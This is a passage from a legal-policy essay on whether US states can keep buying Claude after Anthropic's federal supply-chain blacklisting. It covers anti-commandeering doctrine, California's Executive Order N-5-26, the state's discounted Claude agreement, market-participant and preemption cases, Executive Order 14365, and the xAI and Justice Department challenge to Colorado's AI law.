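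Even a carefully drafted federal law would be weaker where it covered a state's rules for its own use of AI. A law that stopped California from deciding which models its motor vehicle department may use would be hard to describe as giving developers a right.

A federal requirement that state agencies report which AI tools they use is the hardest to predict. O'Connor pointed out in *Printz* that the Court had not decided whether Congress can impose purely ministerial reporting duties, such as a law requiring police to report missing children to the Justice Department. *Brackeen* upheld reporting by state courts, but for reasons that do not apply to a motor vehicle department or a public hospital. The requirement would probably stand if the reports fed a federal survey that large companies also had to answer. If federal officials used the reports to find and pursue states that still bought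 from a blacklisted vendor, the requirement would look much more like making state employees help run the blacklist.

The federal government should therefore be careful about how it words a law. A law aimed at states can fail where one aimed at the vendor succeeds, even if California loses Claude either way. The wording also determines who has to do the work. If Congress regulates vendors, federal staff have to enforce the law and federal politicians have to defend it.

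The Secretary of War holds none of these powers alone, and an executive order would have to comply with the anti-commandeering rule and be authorised by law.

### Immigration cases

The fullest recent test of the rule has come from immigration cases. Federal agents often depend on local jails and police to tell them who is in custody and when those people will be released. During President Trump's first term, the federal government sued California over three laws. SB 54 limited how far state and local police could cooperate with immigration authorities. AB 450 required employers to warn workers about federal inspections, and AB 103 provided for state inspections of facilities that held immigration detainees.

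The trial judge refused to block most of this. On SB 54, he reasoned that "refusing to help" is not the same as impeding, according to *Ninth Circuit Affirms Much of District Court Decision Not to Enjoin Enforcement*, a summary by the CPOA, a California police officers' association. The Ninth Circuit largely affirmed his decision in *United States v. California* (2019). It accepted that SB 54 might well frustrate immigration enforcement. But it held that Congress could expect cooperation but not require it, as an excerpt on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy shows.

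The Justice Department (2019) asked the Supreme Court to take the case. It argued that the limits on sharing information conflicted with 8 U.S.C. § 1373, a federal statute that bars state and local governments from restricting the exchange of immigration-status information with federal authorities. It also argued that the anti-commandeering rule did not protect SB 54. The Court declined to hear the case in June 2020, which left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place but did not make it national law.

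California did worse in court when it went beyond withholding its own help. The Ninth Circuit struck down part of AB 103 because it burdened the federal government, according to Justia, a legal information site. The trial judge had also blocked a part of AB 450 that fined private employers who voluntarily let immigration agents into non-public areas. A state has much less power to stop a private company from cooperating with the federal government than to stop its own sheriffs. An AI vendor is a private company like those employers, so a state could not cite SB 54 to defend an order that a vendor refuse federal work.

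The second Trump administration brought new suits in 2025 against Illinois, New York, Los Angeles and others. In July 2025 Judge Lindsay Jenkins dismissed the suit against Illinois, Chicago and Cook County, holding that the Tenth Amendment protected their decision not to take part in civil immigration enforcement. In November 2025 Judge Mae D'Agostino dismissed a challenge to New York's limits on immigration arrests at state courthouses. She reasoned that forcing the state to let federal agents exploit its employees' work would commandeer those employees.

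Other courts need not follow these trial-court rulings, but they suggest that the rule still protects a government that only declines to help, even where federal power is very strong. The administration has also tried to cut grants to these places, which raises separate questions about federal spending.

The immigration cases are only a partial guide to AI. Local jails hold people whom federal agents want, but the Department of War needs little from a state to exclude a vendor from its own systems. State cooperation would matter more if Washington extended a blacklist to civilian uses. Suppose Congress banned a vendor's models from the electricity grid and told state utility commissions to inspect power companies for them. The commissions could refuse, and Washington would have to hire its own inspectors, but the power companies would still be bound by the ban.

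### Arguments for and against the rule

Judges have disagreed about the rule from the start. In *New York*, Justice Byron White pointed out that the states had worked out the waste plan among themselves and then asked Congress to enact it. New York had taken the benefits before attacking the part it disliked. O'Connor answered that the Constitution divides power to protect individuals, so state officials cannot waive that protection. Justice John Paul Stevens argued that Congress had long told states to implement federal law on subjects including railroads, schools, prisons, elections and the military draft.

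Stevens returned to this in his *Printz* dissent, warning that a national emergency might call for help from local officers before federal staff could arrive. This seems the most serious practical objection. If an AI system were spreading through public hospitals and water utilities and causing damage, Washington might need state employees to shut it down within hours. *Condon* suggests that Congress could lawfully order every operator, public or private, to disconnect the system, but Congress could not make state police check that they had. In practice, most states would probably help without being ordered to, but the rule leaves that decision to them.

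The anti-commandeering rule may also work against states that want room to make their own policy. If Congress cannot enlist them, it can instead regulate the whole subject itself and displace their laws, including those on AI safety. O'Connor acknowledged this and thought it better than commandeering because voters would know whom to blame.

Scholars also disagree about how far the rule extends. Tweedy (2025) notes that every case applying it before *Brackeen* involved Congress's power over interstate commerce, and argues that it should hardly apply to laws on Native American affairs, except where Congress orders state legislatures to enact specific laws. The government could make a similar argument about Congress's power to raise and support armies, though Tweedy's essay isn't about defence. *Torres v. Texas Department of Public Safety* (2022) would give that argument some support, because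 the Supreme Court held that states had given up their immunity from certain lawsuits when Congress legislates under its war powers. But *Torres* did not involve an order to state officers, and in *New York* the Court rejected the idea that a strong federal interest is enough to override the rule. Still, a court's ruling on a law about AI vendors would be harder to predict if the law rested on the war powers than if it rested on the commerce power.

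Bach (2025), in *The Federal Government Cannot Prohibit the Exercise of a Core State Sovereign Function*, wants to move the rule in the opposite direction. He reads *Brackeen* as leaving room to strike down a general law that, in practice, prevents a state from carrying out a core function, such as prosecuting crimes, so a state might have some defence even against such a law. I doubt this would protect a state's software subscription. The state would have to show that it could not carry out a core function without one vendor's model, which is difficult when several companies sell similar products.

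*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) makes a more radical proposal. It draws on early modern Protestant political thought to argue that local institutions should be able to accept or reject algorithmic tools in their own domains, and that federal agencies may not compel or preempt local authority. Existing doctrine doesn't go nearly that far. *Murphy* reaffirmed that valid federal regulation of private actors overrides state law.

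The rule is hard to use even within its current limits. SCOCAblog notes that Tenth Amendment defences were largely ineffective until states won a few recent commandeering cases, and that violations are still hard to prove.

### The vendor has no right of its own

The main problem for an AI company is that the rule protects governments rather than their vendors. It lets California decline to join a federal boycott, but it gives Anthropic no right to California's business. If a later governor cancelled the subscriptions, Anthropic would have only the rights in its contract. The rule equally protects a state that follows the Pentagon in dropping Claude.

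A vendor might be able to raise the anti-commandeering rule in court. In *Bond v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court let a criminal defendant argue that the federal law she was charged under invaded the powers of the states. In *Brackeen*, the Court did not need to decide whether the families could bring commandeering claims, because Texas could. If a court let Anthropic challenge a federal order forbidding states to buy from it, and Anthropic won, each state would again be free to choose, but the company would still have to persuade the states to buy.

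A state also cannot simply sue on the vendor's behalf. *Brackeen* repeated the settled principle that a state cannot sue the federal government as the protector of its citizens. The state needs an injury of its own. Losing access to software it had paid for might qualify, but disapproving of how Washington treated a local company would not.

The rule is even less help with private customers who became nervous about Anthropic because of the blacklisting. Congress can regulate those businesses directly, and the Department of War can decide which of them to hire, so a defence contractor in San Diego does not share California's freedom to keep buying Claude.

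## State purchasing from a blacklisted vendor

On March 30, 2026, four days after Judge Lin first blocked the blacklisting, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-5-26* on how California buys AI. The order does not mention Anthropic, and only one of its five clauses deals with federal blacklistings. Newsom did not need federal approval to issue it because it instructs state employees about state purchases.

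### The clauses of Order N-5-26

The first clause gave California's Department of General Services and Department of Technology 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. Vendors would attest to their safeguards against illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, against harmful bias, and against violations of civil liberties, including unlawful detention and surveillance.

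The clause requires less than Anthropic's own safety commitments. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance that existing law might allow, while the clause seems to cover only surveillance that is already unlawful. A company that had accepted the Department of War's "all lawful uses" term could probably sign the certification truthfully. The clause also doesn't mention weapons, though its list of misuses is open-ended.

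The second clause requires the state's chief information security officer to review any "new" federal supply-chain risk designation. If the officer concludes that a designation is "improper", the two departments must issue guidance so that state agencies can easily keep buying from the company, though the guidance would not oblige them to. The officer may also review other changes in federal procurement and recommend a response.

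The word "new" may exclude Anthropic, because Hegseth had signed his determinations almost four weeks earlier. California could argue that a later federal decision reopened the matter. On June 4 Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had received the government's decision on reconsidering the designation, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. But it is not clear that a decision leaving the designation in place would count as new.

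The order doesn't define "improper" either. The officer could ask whether the federal government followed its own procurement law, or whether the product is unsafe. A state buyer needs to know whether the product suits the state, which neither question addresses. The D.C. Circuit upheld one designation partly because Claude might refuse a task during a military operation. That could be a good reason for the army to avoid Claude without being a reason for a motor vehicle department to avoid it. As written, the clause leads to guidance only if a state official finds fault with the federal decision, which is harder now that a federal appeals court has upheld it.

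The third clause asked the state's Government Operations Agency for reforms to keep California from contracting with companies "judicially determined to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties". Because it depends on a court ruling, officials could not use it to exclude a vendor merely for working on a federal programme they disliked. It would probably apply to few AI companies. The order gives freedom of speech as an example of a civil liberty, but the First Amendment restrains governments, not private firms. The clause carries more legal risk than the rest of the order because the Supreme Court struck down a similar Wisconsin rule in 1986.

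The fourth clause directs the same agency to give state employees access to vetted AI tools, along with training, a pilot website organised around events such as starting a business, and a toolkit for collecting less personal data. The fifth calls for guidance on watermarking AI-generated images and video.

A closing paragraph states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the state, so a vendor could not sue to force a review if the security officer never reviewed its designation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor can withdraw the order.

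### What followed the order

The security officer does not appear to have published any finding on Anthropic. The recommendations on certifications and contractor rules, which were due by July 28, do not appear to be public either. When the California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) recounted Newsom's record on AI in September, it described the guidelines, reports and pilot projects that followed his 2023 order, but gave only the aims of the March order. Officials may well have sent him recommendations privately, but a vendor deciding whether to resist federal pressure can't base its plans on recommendations it hasn't seen.

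No other state or city appears to have set up a similar review, and a state can buy from Anthropic without one. Texas and California are involved in a $15 million Anthropic programme that offers state and local governments AI credits for cyber defence, according to SamSearch's *Anthropic Unveils $15M Cyber Defense Initiative for State and Local Governments*.

### The Claude agreement

On June 29 Governor Gavin Newsom's office announced that California state agencies could buy Claude at half price per user. Anthropic also provides free staff training, technical assistance and advice from its developers on fitting Claude into an agency's work. Cities and counties get the same offer. Agencies buy through a new state portal that lists AI tools and their prices, and Claude is the first AI productivity tool available there to all agencies.

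No agency has to buy anything, as far as the published terms show. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) describes an agreement that "allows" departments to buy at a discount.

The governor's announcement doesn't disclose the agreement's total value, its length, the number of seats or the list price to which the 50% discount applies. It also doesn't mention a minimum purchase or what would happen if a federal rule later interfered with the agreement. Without these terms, it is hard to estimate what the deal is worth to Anthropic.

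Some of the sales will replace existing ones. California had already used Claude to run Engaged California, a platform where residents deliberate about policy, and to develop Poppy, an AI tool that state workers designed for their colleagues. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives California Government a Discount on Claude*, citing Politico, reported a prediction that many departments would switch their existing usage to the new contract. A department that switched from full price without adding users would pay Anthropic less than before.

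The announcement doesn't mention the federal designation, although The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026) opens by contrasting the deal with it. Chris Given, the state's chief information officer, told Politico that the designation had not come up in the contract talks, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. If so, California bought Claude as it would buy any other software and never used the review that Newsom had ordered. By August the California Governor's Office (2026) was presenting the deal as one of its efficiency measures.

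Treating the deal as ordinary purchasing also helps California legally, since it fits the state's role as a market participant.

### The state as a market participant

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause, and it doesn't apply when the state itself is buying or selling.

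In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a cement plant owned by South Dakota could serve South Dakotans first during a shortage. The plant began doing so in 1978, and Reeves, a Wyoming concrete company that had bought about 95% of its cement there, had to cut production by roughly three-quarters. The majority saw no reason to deny a state that went into business a private company's freedom to choose its customers. The dissenters thought the policy was just the kind of protectionism that the Commerce Clause was meant to stop.

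Under *Reeves*, California could have chosen Claude partly because Anthropic is Californian, and an AI vendor in another state would have no claim under the dormant Commerce Clause.

This freedom extends only to the market in which the state is trading. Alaska sold timber from state land on condition that the buyer partly process it in Alaska before shipping it out. A company that exported logs to Japan challenged the condition. In *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), four justices, one short of a majority, reasoned that Alaska was selling timber but regulating timber processing, a market in which it did not trade.

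A state trying to protect a safety commitment might easily make Alaska's mistake. California can specify how Claude must work on California's systems. But if it also asked Anthropic to promise, as a term of the sale, to keep its limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare for every customer, that term would govern Anthropic's dealings with the Department of War, in a market where California is neither buyer nor seller.

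Federal statutes can also preempt what a state does as a market participant. Wisconsin refused for three years to buy from any company that courts and the National Labor Relations Board had found to have broken federal labour law three times within five years. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), a unanimous Supreme Court struck the rule down because Congress had given the board the job of enforcing that law and Wisconsin had added its own penalty. Private buyers could have boycotted the same companies, but the Court held that the kind of power governments have justifies special limits on them.

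The Court reached a different result in *Boston Harbor* (1993). A Massachusetts agency was cleaning up the harbour and required every contractor to accept a labour agreement with a ten-year ban on strikes. The Court reasoned that a private owner with a huge project and a deadline might want the same thing. The requirement applied to one job, whereas Wisconsin had punished companies for conduct unrelated to their work for the state.

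After these cases, a court is likely to ask whether a state wants good performance on its own contract or a change in how companies behave generally. The Claude agreement passes easily, because the state is getting cheaper software for its staff. The certifications in Newsom's order are more open to challenge. The order's introduction calls public procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior", and a challenger would quote that line. *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008) concerned a California law that barred employers from using state funds to oppose unions. The Supreme Court relied partly on the law's stated purpose when it held that the state had acted as a regulator rather than a buyer.

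A challenger would still have to find a federal law that conflicts with the certifications. *Gould*, *Boston Harbor* and *Brown* all involved the National Labor Relations Act, which displaces an unusually large amount of state law. Congress has passed no similar law on AI vendors' safeguards for civil liberties. Someone challenging the proposed exclusion of companies that courts have found to violate civil liberties would have the same difficulty, unless the violation was of a federal statute whose penalties Congress meant to be exclusive.

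### How Massachusetts lost its Burma law

In June 1996 Massachusetts barred its agencies, with some exceptions, from buying from companies that did business with Burma, whose military government was notorious for abusing human rights. Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions. It cut off most aid to Burma and let the president ban new American investment there. It also told him to work with other countries on a common strategy and allowed him to waive the sanctions for national security.

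A trade group with members on Massachusetts's list sued. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the federal law preempted the state one. Congress had let the president tighten or relax federal sanctions, but he could not lift the Massachusetts penalty. The state also penalized companies for business that Congress had chosen not to restrict, and the European Union and Japan had complained about the law to the World Trade Organization. The Court cited *Gould* in rejecting the argument that a state avoids preemption when it is only spending its own money.

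Massachusetts argued that Congress knew about the state's law and had not overridden it. The Court gave this little weight, because courts can find a conflict even when Congress is silent. California therefore cannot rely entirely on the fact that the designation statutes don't mention state purchases.

The federal government could make a serious argument based on *Crosby*. Defence, like foreign policy, is a federal responsibility. If the Secretary of War decides that a vendor's restrictions endanger military operations, a state that replaces the vendor's lost sales reduces the pressure on it to remove those restrictions. Fifty states doing this could frustrate a national decision, as Massachusetts did in that case.

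There are good replies, though. Congress wrote the designation statutes to keep dangerous products out of federal systems, and Claude in a California state office is not in a federal system. The statutes do not let the secretary adjust economic penalties until a vendor changes its terms, whereas the Burma law gave the president roughly that kind of power. The government would also have trouble making the argument in court, because claiming that the designation was meant to put economic pressure on Anthropic would support Anthropic's case that it was a punishment.

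### Shunning one vendor and keeping another

Massachusetts and Wisconsin both refused to buy from companies because of what those companies did elsewhere. California chose to keep buying from Anthropic, which the federal government shuns. It has not penalised Anthropic's competitors for anything, and no federal statute requires states to avoid Anthropic. The economic effects may still look similar, since a competitor misses out on any contract that goes to Anthropic.

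California's motive probably matters less when it buys from a vendor than it would if it refused to buy. If Newsom had announced that the state was buying Claude to help Anthropic resist the Pentagon, the federal government could quote him as evidence of motive, but it would still need a federal law that the purchase violated.

If California stopped buying from every AI company that accepted the department's "all lawful uses" clause, vendors would have to weigh the state's business against the Pentagon's. This might do more for safety commitments than any discount, but it would probably be illegal. The state would be punishing companies for agreeing to terms that the federal government demands, which raises the problem in *Gould* and discriminates against federal contractors, in breach of intergovernmental immunity.

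King County, which includes Seattle, tried something close to this in 2019. Its executive ordered that future leases at the county's airport bar aircraft-service companies from handling deportation charter flights. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings also bind federal trial courts in California, held that the order unlawfully discriminated against the federal government. The court rejected the county's argument that it was acting only as a market participant.

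California has safer options if it cares about how vendors behave. It could require that any AI it buys not carry out mass surveillance of Californians on the state's behalf, and apply the rule equally to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A vendor could follow that rule and still sell anything to the Pentagon, so the rule would protect Californians from their own state government but would not help the vendor keep its commitment in federal work.

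### A health department with federal grants

States get much of their money from the federal government, so federal funds may cover part of a state's purchase. Suppose a state health department spends $400,000 a year on Claude and charges $240,000 of that to disease control and Medicaid grants from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). After Trump's post, HHS told its own staff that it would disable Claude, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted. No general federal rule appears to require the state department to do the same, but several could affect the purchase if the federal government changed them or used them aggressively.

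The designation still in force doesn't apply to the health department, which is not a Department of War contractor. A finding by HHS under the 2018 act wouldn't apply to the grant money either. A grant is financial assistance to the state, not a purchase from it, so federal purchasing rules don't govern how the state spends the money.

A separate set of federal rules, the Uniform Guidance, covers grants. States must generally follow the same purchasing rules for grant money as for their own, with a few extra requirements on matters such as recycled materials. A county health department must follow more detailed federal standards on competition and records. Neither set of standards requires a grant recipient to avoid a company that the Department of War has designated.

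The guidance does forbid spending grants on certain telecommunications and surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. Congress ordered that ban in 2018, which shows that it can apply a vendor ban to grant money when it chooses to. The same law is stricter with federal contractors, because it bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses the equipment as an important part of any system, even if the company bought it with non-federal money.

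If Congress copied the grant rule for Claude, the health department could keep using Claude by paying the $240,000 from state funds. If Congress instead extended the contractor rule to grants, the department would have to choose between Claude and its federal grants. That would raise the separate question of what conditions Congress may attach to grants.

Debarment would go further than the current designation and would require no new law. A federal agency can debar a company for causes such as fraud or serious failure to perform a contract. Grant recipients may not then use grant money for contracts worth $25,000 or more with that company. But the company gets notice and a chance to contest the decision, and the agency has to prove its grounds. An open disagreement about contract terms would be a weak basis for debarment.

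Advance federal approval is a less visible control that may matter more in practice. A state needs it for larger Medicaid computer projects if it wants the federal government to pay its share. Federal officials could delay a project built on Claude without issuing a rule about Anthropic. They would need a reason connected to the programme, but even a delay that the state eventually overturned could push it towards another vendor. A new claims system would need this approval, though a small subscription might not.

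The other federal control is over data. State agencies that check Medicaid eligibility may receive federal tax information, and the Internal Revenue Service requires cloud services that handle it to have authorisation under FedRAMP, a federal security programme. Claude received authorisation at the programme's highest level in June 2025. If the federal government withdrew that authorisation, the health department could not use Claude with the tax data, even if the state paid the whole bill.

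The department might also be a federal contractor for part of its work. For example, states sell birth and death records to HHS under contract. An HHS exclusion could then cover the department's use of Claude to prepare those records, but not to inspect restaurants.

Agencies can also act before anyone has worked out the law. In March the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, told its teams to "pause work" it funded if that work used Anthropic's AI. Judge Lin later ruled the department's orders unlawful. A state health department that received a similar message from HHS might stop using Claude the same day, before settling the legal questions.

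### Whether a state can sue for its vendor

To challenge the blacklisting itself, a state would first have to show standing, meaning an injury that the federal action caused and that a court could remedy. *Massachusetts v. Mellon* (1923) rules out the most obvious approach. Congress had offered states money for programmes to reduce deaths among mothers and infants, and Massachusetts sued, arguing that the law invaded powers reserved to the states. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because Massachusetts could decline the money and could not sue to protect its residents from a federal law. Those residents were also US citizens, and the federal government represented them in that capacity.

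California would therefore have to rely on harm to itself, and *Brackeen* shows how closely courts examine such a claim. Texas argued that federal preferences for placing Native American children with Native families were racial discrimination, and it cited its spending on records and notices as the harm. The Court found that Texas had no standing to challenge the preferences because those costs came from other parts of the law and would continue without them.

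Financial harm to a state body can give the state standing to sue. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), Missouri won its challenge to federal student loan forgiveness after the Supreme Court found that it had standing because a loan servicer the state had created would lose about $44 million a year in fees.

As a customer, California doesn't yet have a comparable loss, since it can still buy Claude at half price. It could claim that Anthropic might raise its prices or drop the discount after losing federal revenue, but that is speculation. Lower tax receipts from Anthropic would also be a weak basis for a suit. Almost any federal decision affects some state's tax revenue, and courts are reluctant to let states sue over such losses.

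A public university would probably have the best claim. If it used Claude in research under a Department of War contract and had to rebuild its software without it, the designation would have directly caused that cost. The university might still be too late under the 2018 act's 60-day limit, and if it never received a notice, it might not count as a party that can bring a challenge. It could argue that the department had misread the statute, but it couldn't rely on the free-speech claim, which belongs to Anthropic.

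### The missing state briefs

States could have helped Anthropic more easily by filing a brief in its support. Anyone with a useful argument can ask to file a brief in someone else's case, and federal appeals courts let states do so without asking. In the D.C. Circuit, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians filed on Anthropic's side, but no state or city appears on the docket up to late August.

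States would have had no trouble getting permission in California either. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* (2026) accepted five early briefs and let others file on the preliminary injunction without asking permission. Anthropic's supporters had only until March 13, four days after it sued, to file. But the case continued for another five months, and no state appears to have filed in that court. When Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, the supporters named in Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* were former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and the theologians.

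A state brief might not have changed much. The D.C. Circuit majority deferred to the military's judgement about military systems, and California's experience with Claude at its motor vehicle department has little bearing on that. That experience would have been more relevant to Judge Lin, who was considering a ban across the civilian government, but Anthropic won most of that case anyway. Still, the state could have offered evidence few other outsiders had, such as its security officer's finding on whether Claude was safe for public agencies to use. If the D.C. Circuit agrees to rehear the case, California may have another chance to file a brief.

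## When federal law overrides state AI law

California's purchase of Claude probably does not violate any current federal law. State laws that regulate AI companies are more vulnerable, because Congress could override most of them with a single statute. It had not done so by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Meanwhile, the Trump administration has tried to weaken those laws through the courts and federal agencies.

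### Express, field and conflict preemption

Express preemption occurs when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. For example, federal law bars states from placing requirements on a medical device that differ from the federal ones or add to them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued a catheter's manufacturer under New York law after the catheter burst in his coronary artery. The Supreme Court ruled eight to one against him because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter after a detailed review, and a verdict that it should have been safer would have added a state requirement. The same clause covers AI software that counts as a medical device. If the agency gave full approval to a program that reads heart scans, New York could not make its developer run further safety tests. However, most AI devices reach the market through a quicker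 process, and the clause protects those much less.

Field preemption occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so complete that it leaves no room for state rules, even rules that match the federal ones. The Supreme Court held in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) that the federal government occupies the field of nuclear safety. It still upheld a California law that stopped new nuclear plants until the country had an approved way to dispose of their waste, because it accepted that the law's purpose was to address cost, not radiation.

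There is so little federal law on AI safety that no court could say today that it occupies the field. That would change if Congress created a licensing agency for frontier models, an idea that senior officials considered in 2026 (Bullock, *Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). California might then lose the power to require its own safety tests but keep the power to refuse a data centre that would strain its electricity grid.

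Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted. It requires neither an express preemption clause nor a full system of federal regulation. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a 1987 Honda argued that the company should have fitted an airbag. Federal rules at the time let carmakers choose among several safety devices, because regulators wanted to introduce airbags gradually. The Court held five to four that her suit was preempted because it would have frustrated that plan, even though Honda could have obeyed both laws by fitting an airbag.

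The federal government has already issued an order that could have made it impossible for an AI vendor to meet both federal and state requirements. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. If a state contract had required Anthropic to supply Fable 5 to every state employee, Anthropic could not have honoured the contract without breaking the federal order. If lawful, the order would have prevailed even if it did not mention state purchasing. Bullock calls the legal authority behind the order potentially questionable.

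### What a president or an agency needs

In 2005 President George W. Bush declared in a memorandum that state courts would follow a ruling of the International Court of Justice. The ruling required the United States to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican nationals whom the police had not informed of their right to contact their consulate. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with the state in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The Court held that the treaties behind the ruling did not bind state courts by themselves, and that the president could not turn them into domestic law without Congress.

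A state court can ignore Trump's order on state AI laws, which has an even weaker legal basis than Bush's memorandum did because it does not carry out any treaty.

A federal agency can preempt state law only by using authority from Congress to make binding law, which usually means proposing a rule, taking comments and answering them. Stating an opinion is not enough. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a drug company relied on the Food and Drug Administration's view that lawsuits over warning labels interfered with the agency's work. The agency had put that view in the introduction to a regulation without first giving the states a chance to comment, and the Supreme Court gave it no weight.

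Federal agencies now have a harder time using old statutes to regulate new technology. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. They also expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance, such as how to regulate AI.

### The results of Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. An earlier draft, leaked in November, named California's frontier safety statute as a target and dismissed catastrophic AI risk as speculative. The final version criticised only Colorado's law on AI discrimination by name. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, thought this change made a federal attack on the California statute "merely probable" instead of "virtually certain".

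The attorney general set up the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026. The order suggests arguing, for example, that state laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with federal regulations. The task force had filed no lawsuits when Baker Botts published *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026), partly because the order called for the Commerce Department to identify suitable laws first. The Justice Department then joined a company's suit against Colorado in April. In August it filed a statement supporting xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a suit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). The department does not appear to have started its own case against a state AI law. It created a separate task force in November to prosecute misuse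 of AI (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026).

The Commerce Department had until March 11 to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. It missed the deadline, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market group, found that it had still not published the list by June. No list appears to have come out since.

This delay has held up other parts of the order. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) 90 days from the list's publication to start considering a national disclosure standard for AI models. Without the list, the FCC has no deadline, and it does not appear to have started. The order's threat to withhold some federal grants from states also depends heavily on the list.

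The FCC would have a weak case for such a standard anyway. Congress gave it power over telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. Even Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preempting state AI laws, called using the Communications Act to do so "a Quixotic exercise in futility", as Bullock noted.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was also late but did more, voting 2–0 on July 1 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC argued that AI companies implicitly promise users accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers a model toward an ideological goal may be violating Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC (2026) reasoned that a state law that pushed a company into such deception would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

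One reply is that a company can usually obey both laws by telling users what it has done. The FTC accepts that honest disclosure can prevent deception, but it might not accept a line buried in the terms of service. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) suggests a stronger federal argument, based on obstacle preemption. State laws might push developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to explain fully to users, which would make deception more likely even without requiring it. A court would still have to accept the FTC's very broad idea of deception. As far as Bullock could tell, the FTC had never used this part of the act to override a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

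EFF (2026), the digital rights group, told the FTC that it could not preempt state laws that Congress had left alone. It also objected that the proposed statement was vague enough to let officials put informal pressure on AI developers. This matters for safety commitments trained into a model, because a company that teaches a model to refuse certain tasks or answer cautiously is steering its output. If the company has not told users prominently, the FTC could ask whether they expected something else. The proposed statement is aimed at ideological bias, so it would be hard to justify investigating an openly published safety policy, but a company in a dispute with the federal government might not want to risk an investigation.

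The statement was still a proposal at the end of November. Even a final version would not bind courts, but companies could cite it when suing a state.

### The Colorado case

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which the governor signed in May 2024, required developers and users of AI systems involved in decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". This included unintentional discrimination, so a developer could be liable if its hiring tool rejected too many applicants from one group. But the definition covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, and it excluded the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity.

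xAI, which makes the Grok model, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026. It asked the federal district court in Colorado to find the law unconstitutional, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The law was due to take effect on June 30.

On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the case as a party and filed its own complaint, asking the court to declare Colorado's AI law invalid and block it. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) described this as the first time the federal government had joined a suit against a state AI law.

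The department argued that Colorado had violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which stops states from discriminating on grounds such as race and sex. It did not rely on preemption. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, the department claimed that Colorado compelled developers to discriminate, because they would have to take account of race or sex to even out their models' results, and that the state also permitted discrimination by exempting efforts to increase diversity.

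This argument had some support in recent law. The Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023, and Justice Antonin Scalia had warned in 2009 that liability for unintended racial effects might one day conflict with equal protection. But federal employment law has imposed that kind of liability since the 1970s, and in 2015 the Court accepted it in housing cases too, while warning against quotas. A broad ruling for the department could have cast doubt on federal civil rights statutes as well as Colorado's law.

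The court never had to decide. On the afternoon the department moved to join, Weiser and xAI filed an agreement that he would not enforce the law for now. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico approved both requests within hours and suspended the case's deadlines, according to Cole in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that mainly requires telling people when AI is used. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

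The administration got a weaker law without any court ruling on whether the 2024 law was constitutional, which may encourage it to join other suits. But it is hard to judge how much the suit mattered. Polis had criticised the law for two years and had supported federal preemption as a way to get rid of it, and legislators had already postponed it once. A state whose leaders supported the law might have kept defending it.

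The federal government still objected after Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one. The FTC used the new law as the main example in its proposed statement in July, because the agency thought developers might still be liable for discrimination by their customers.

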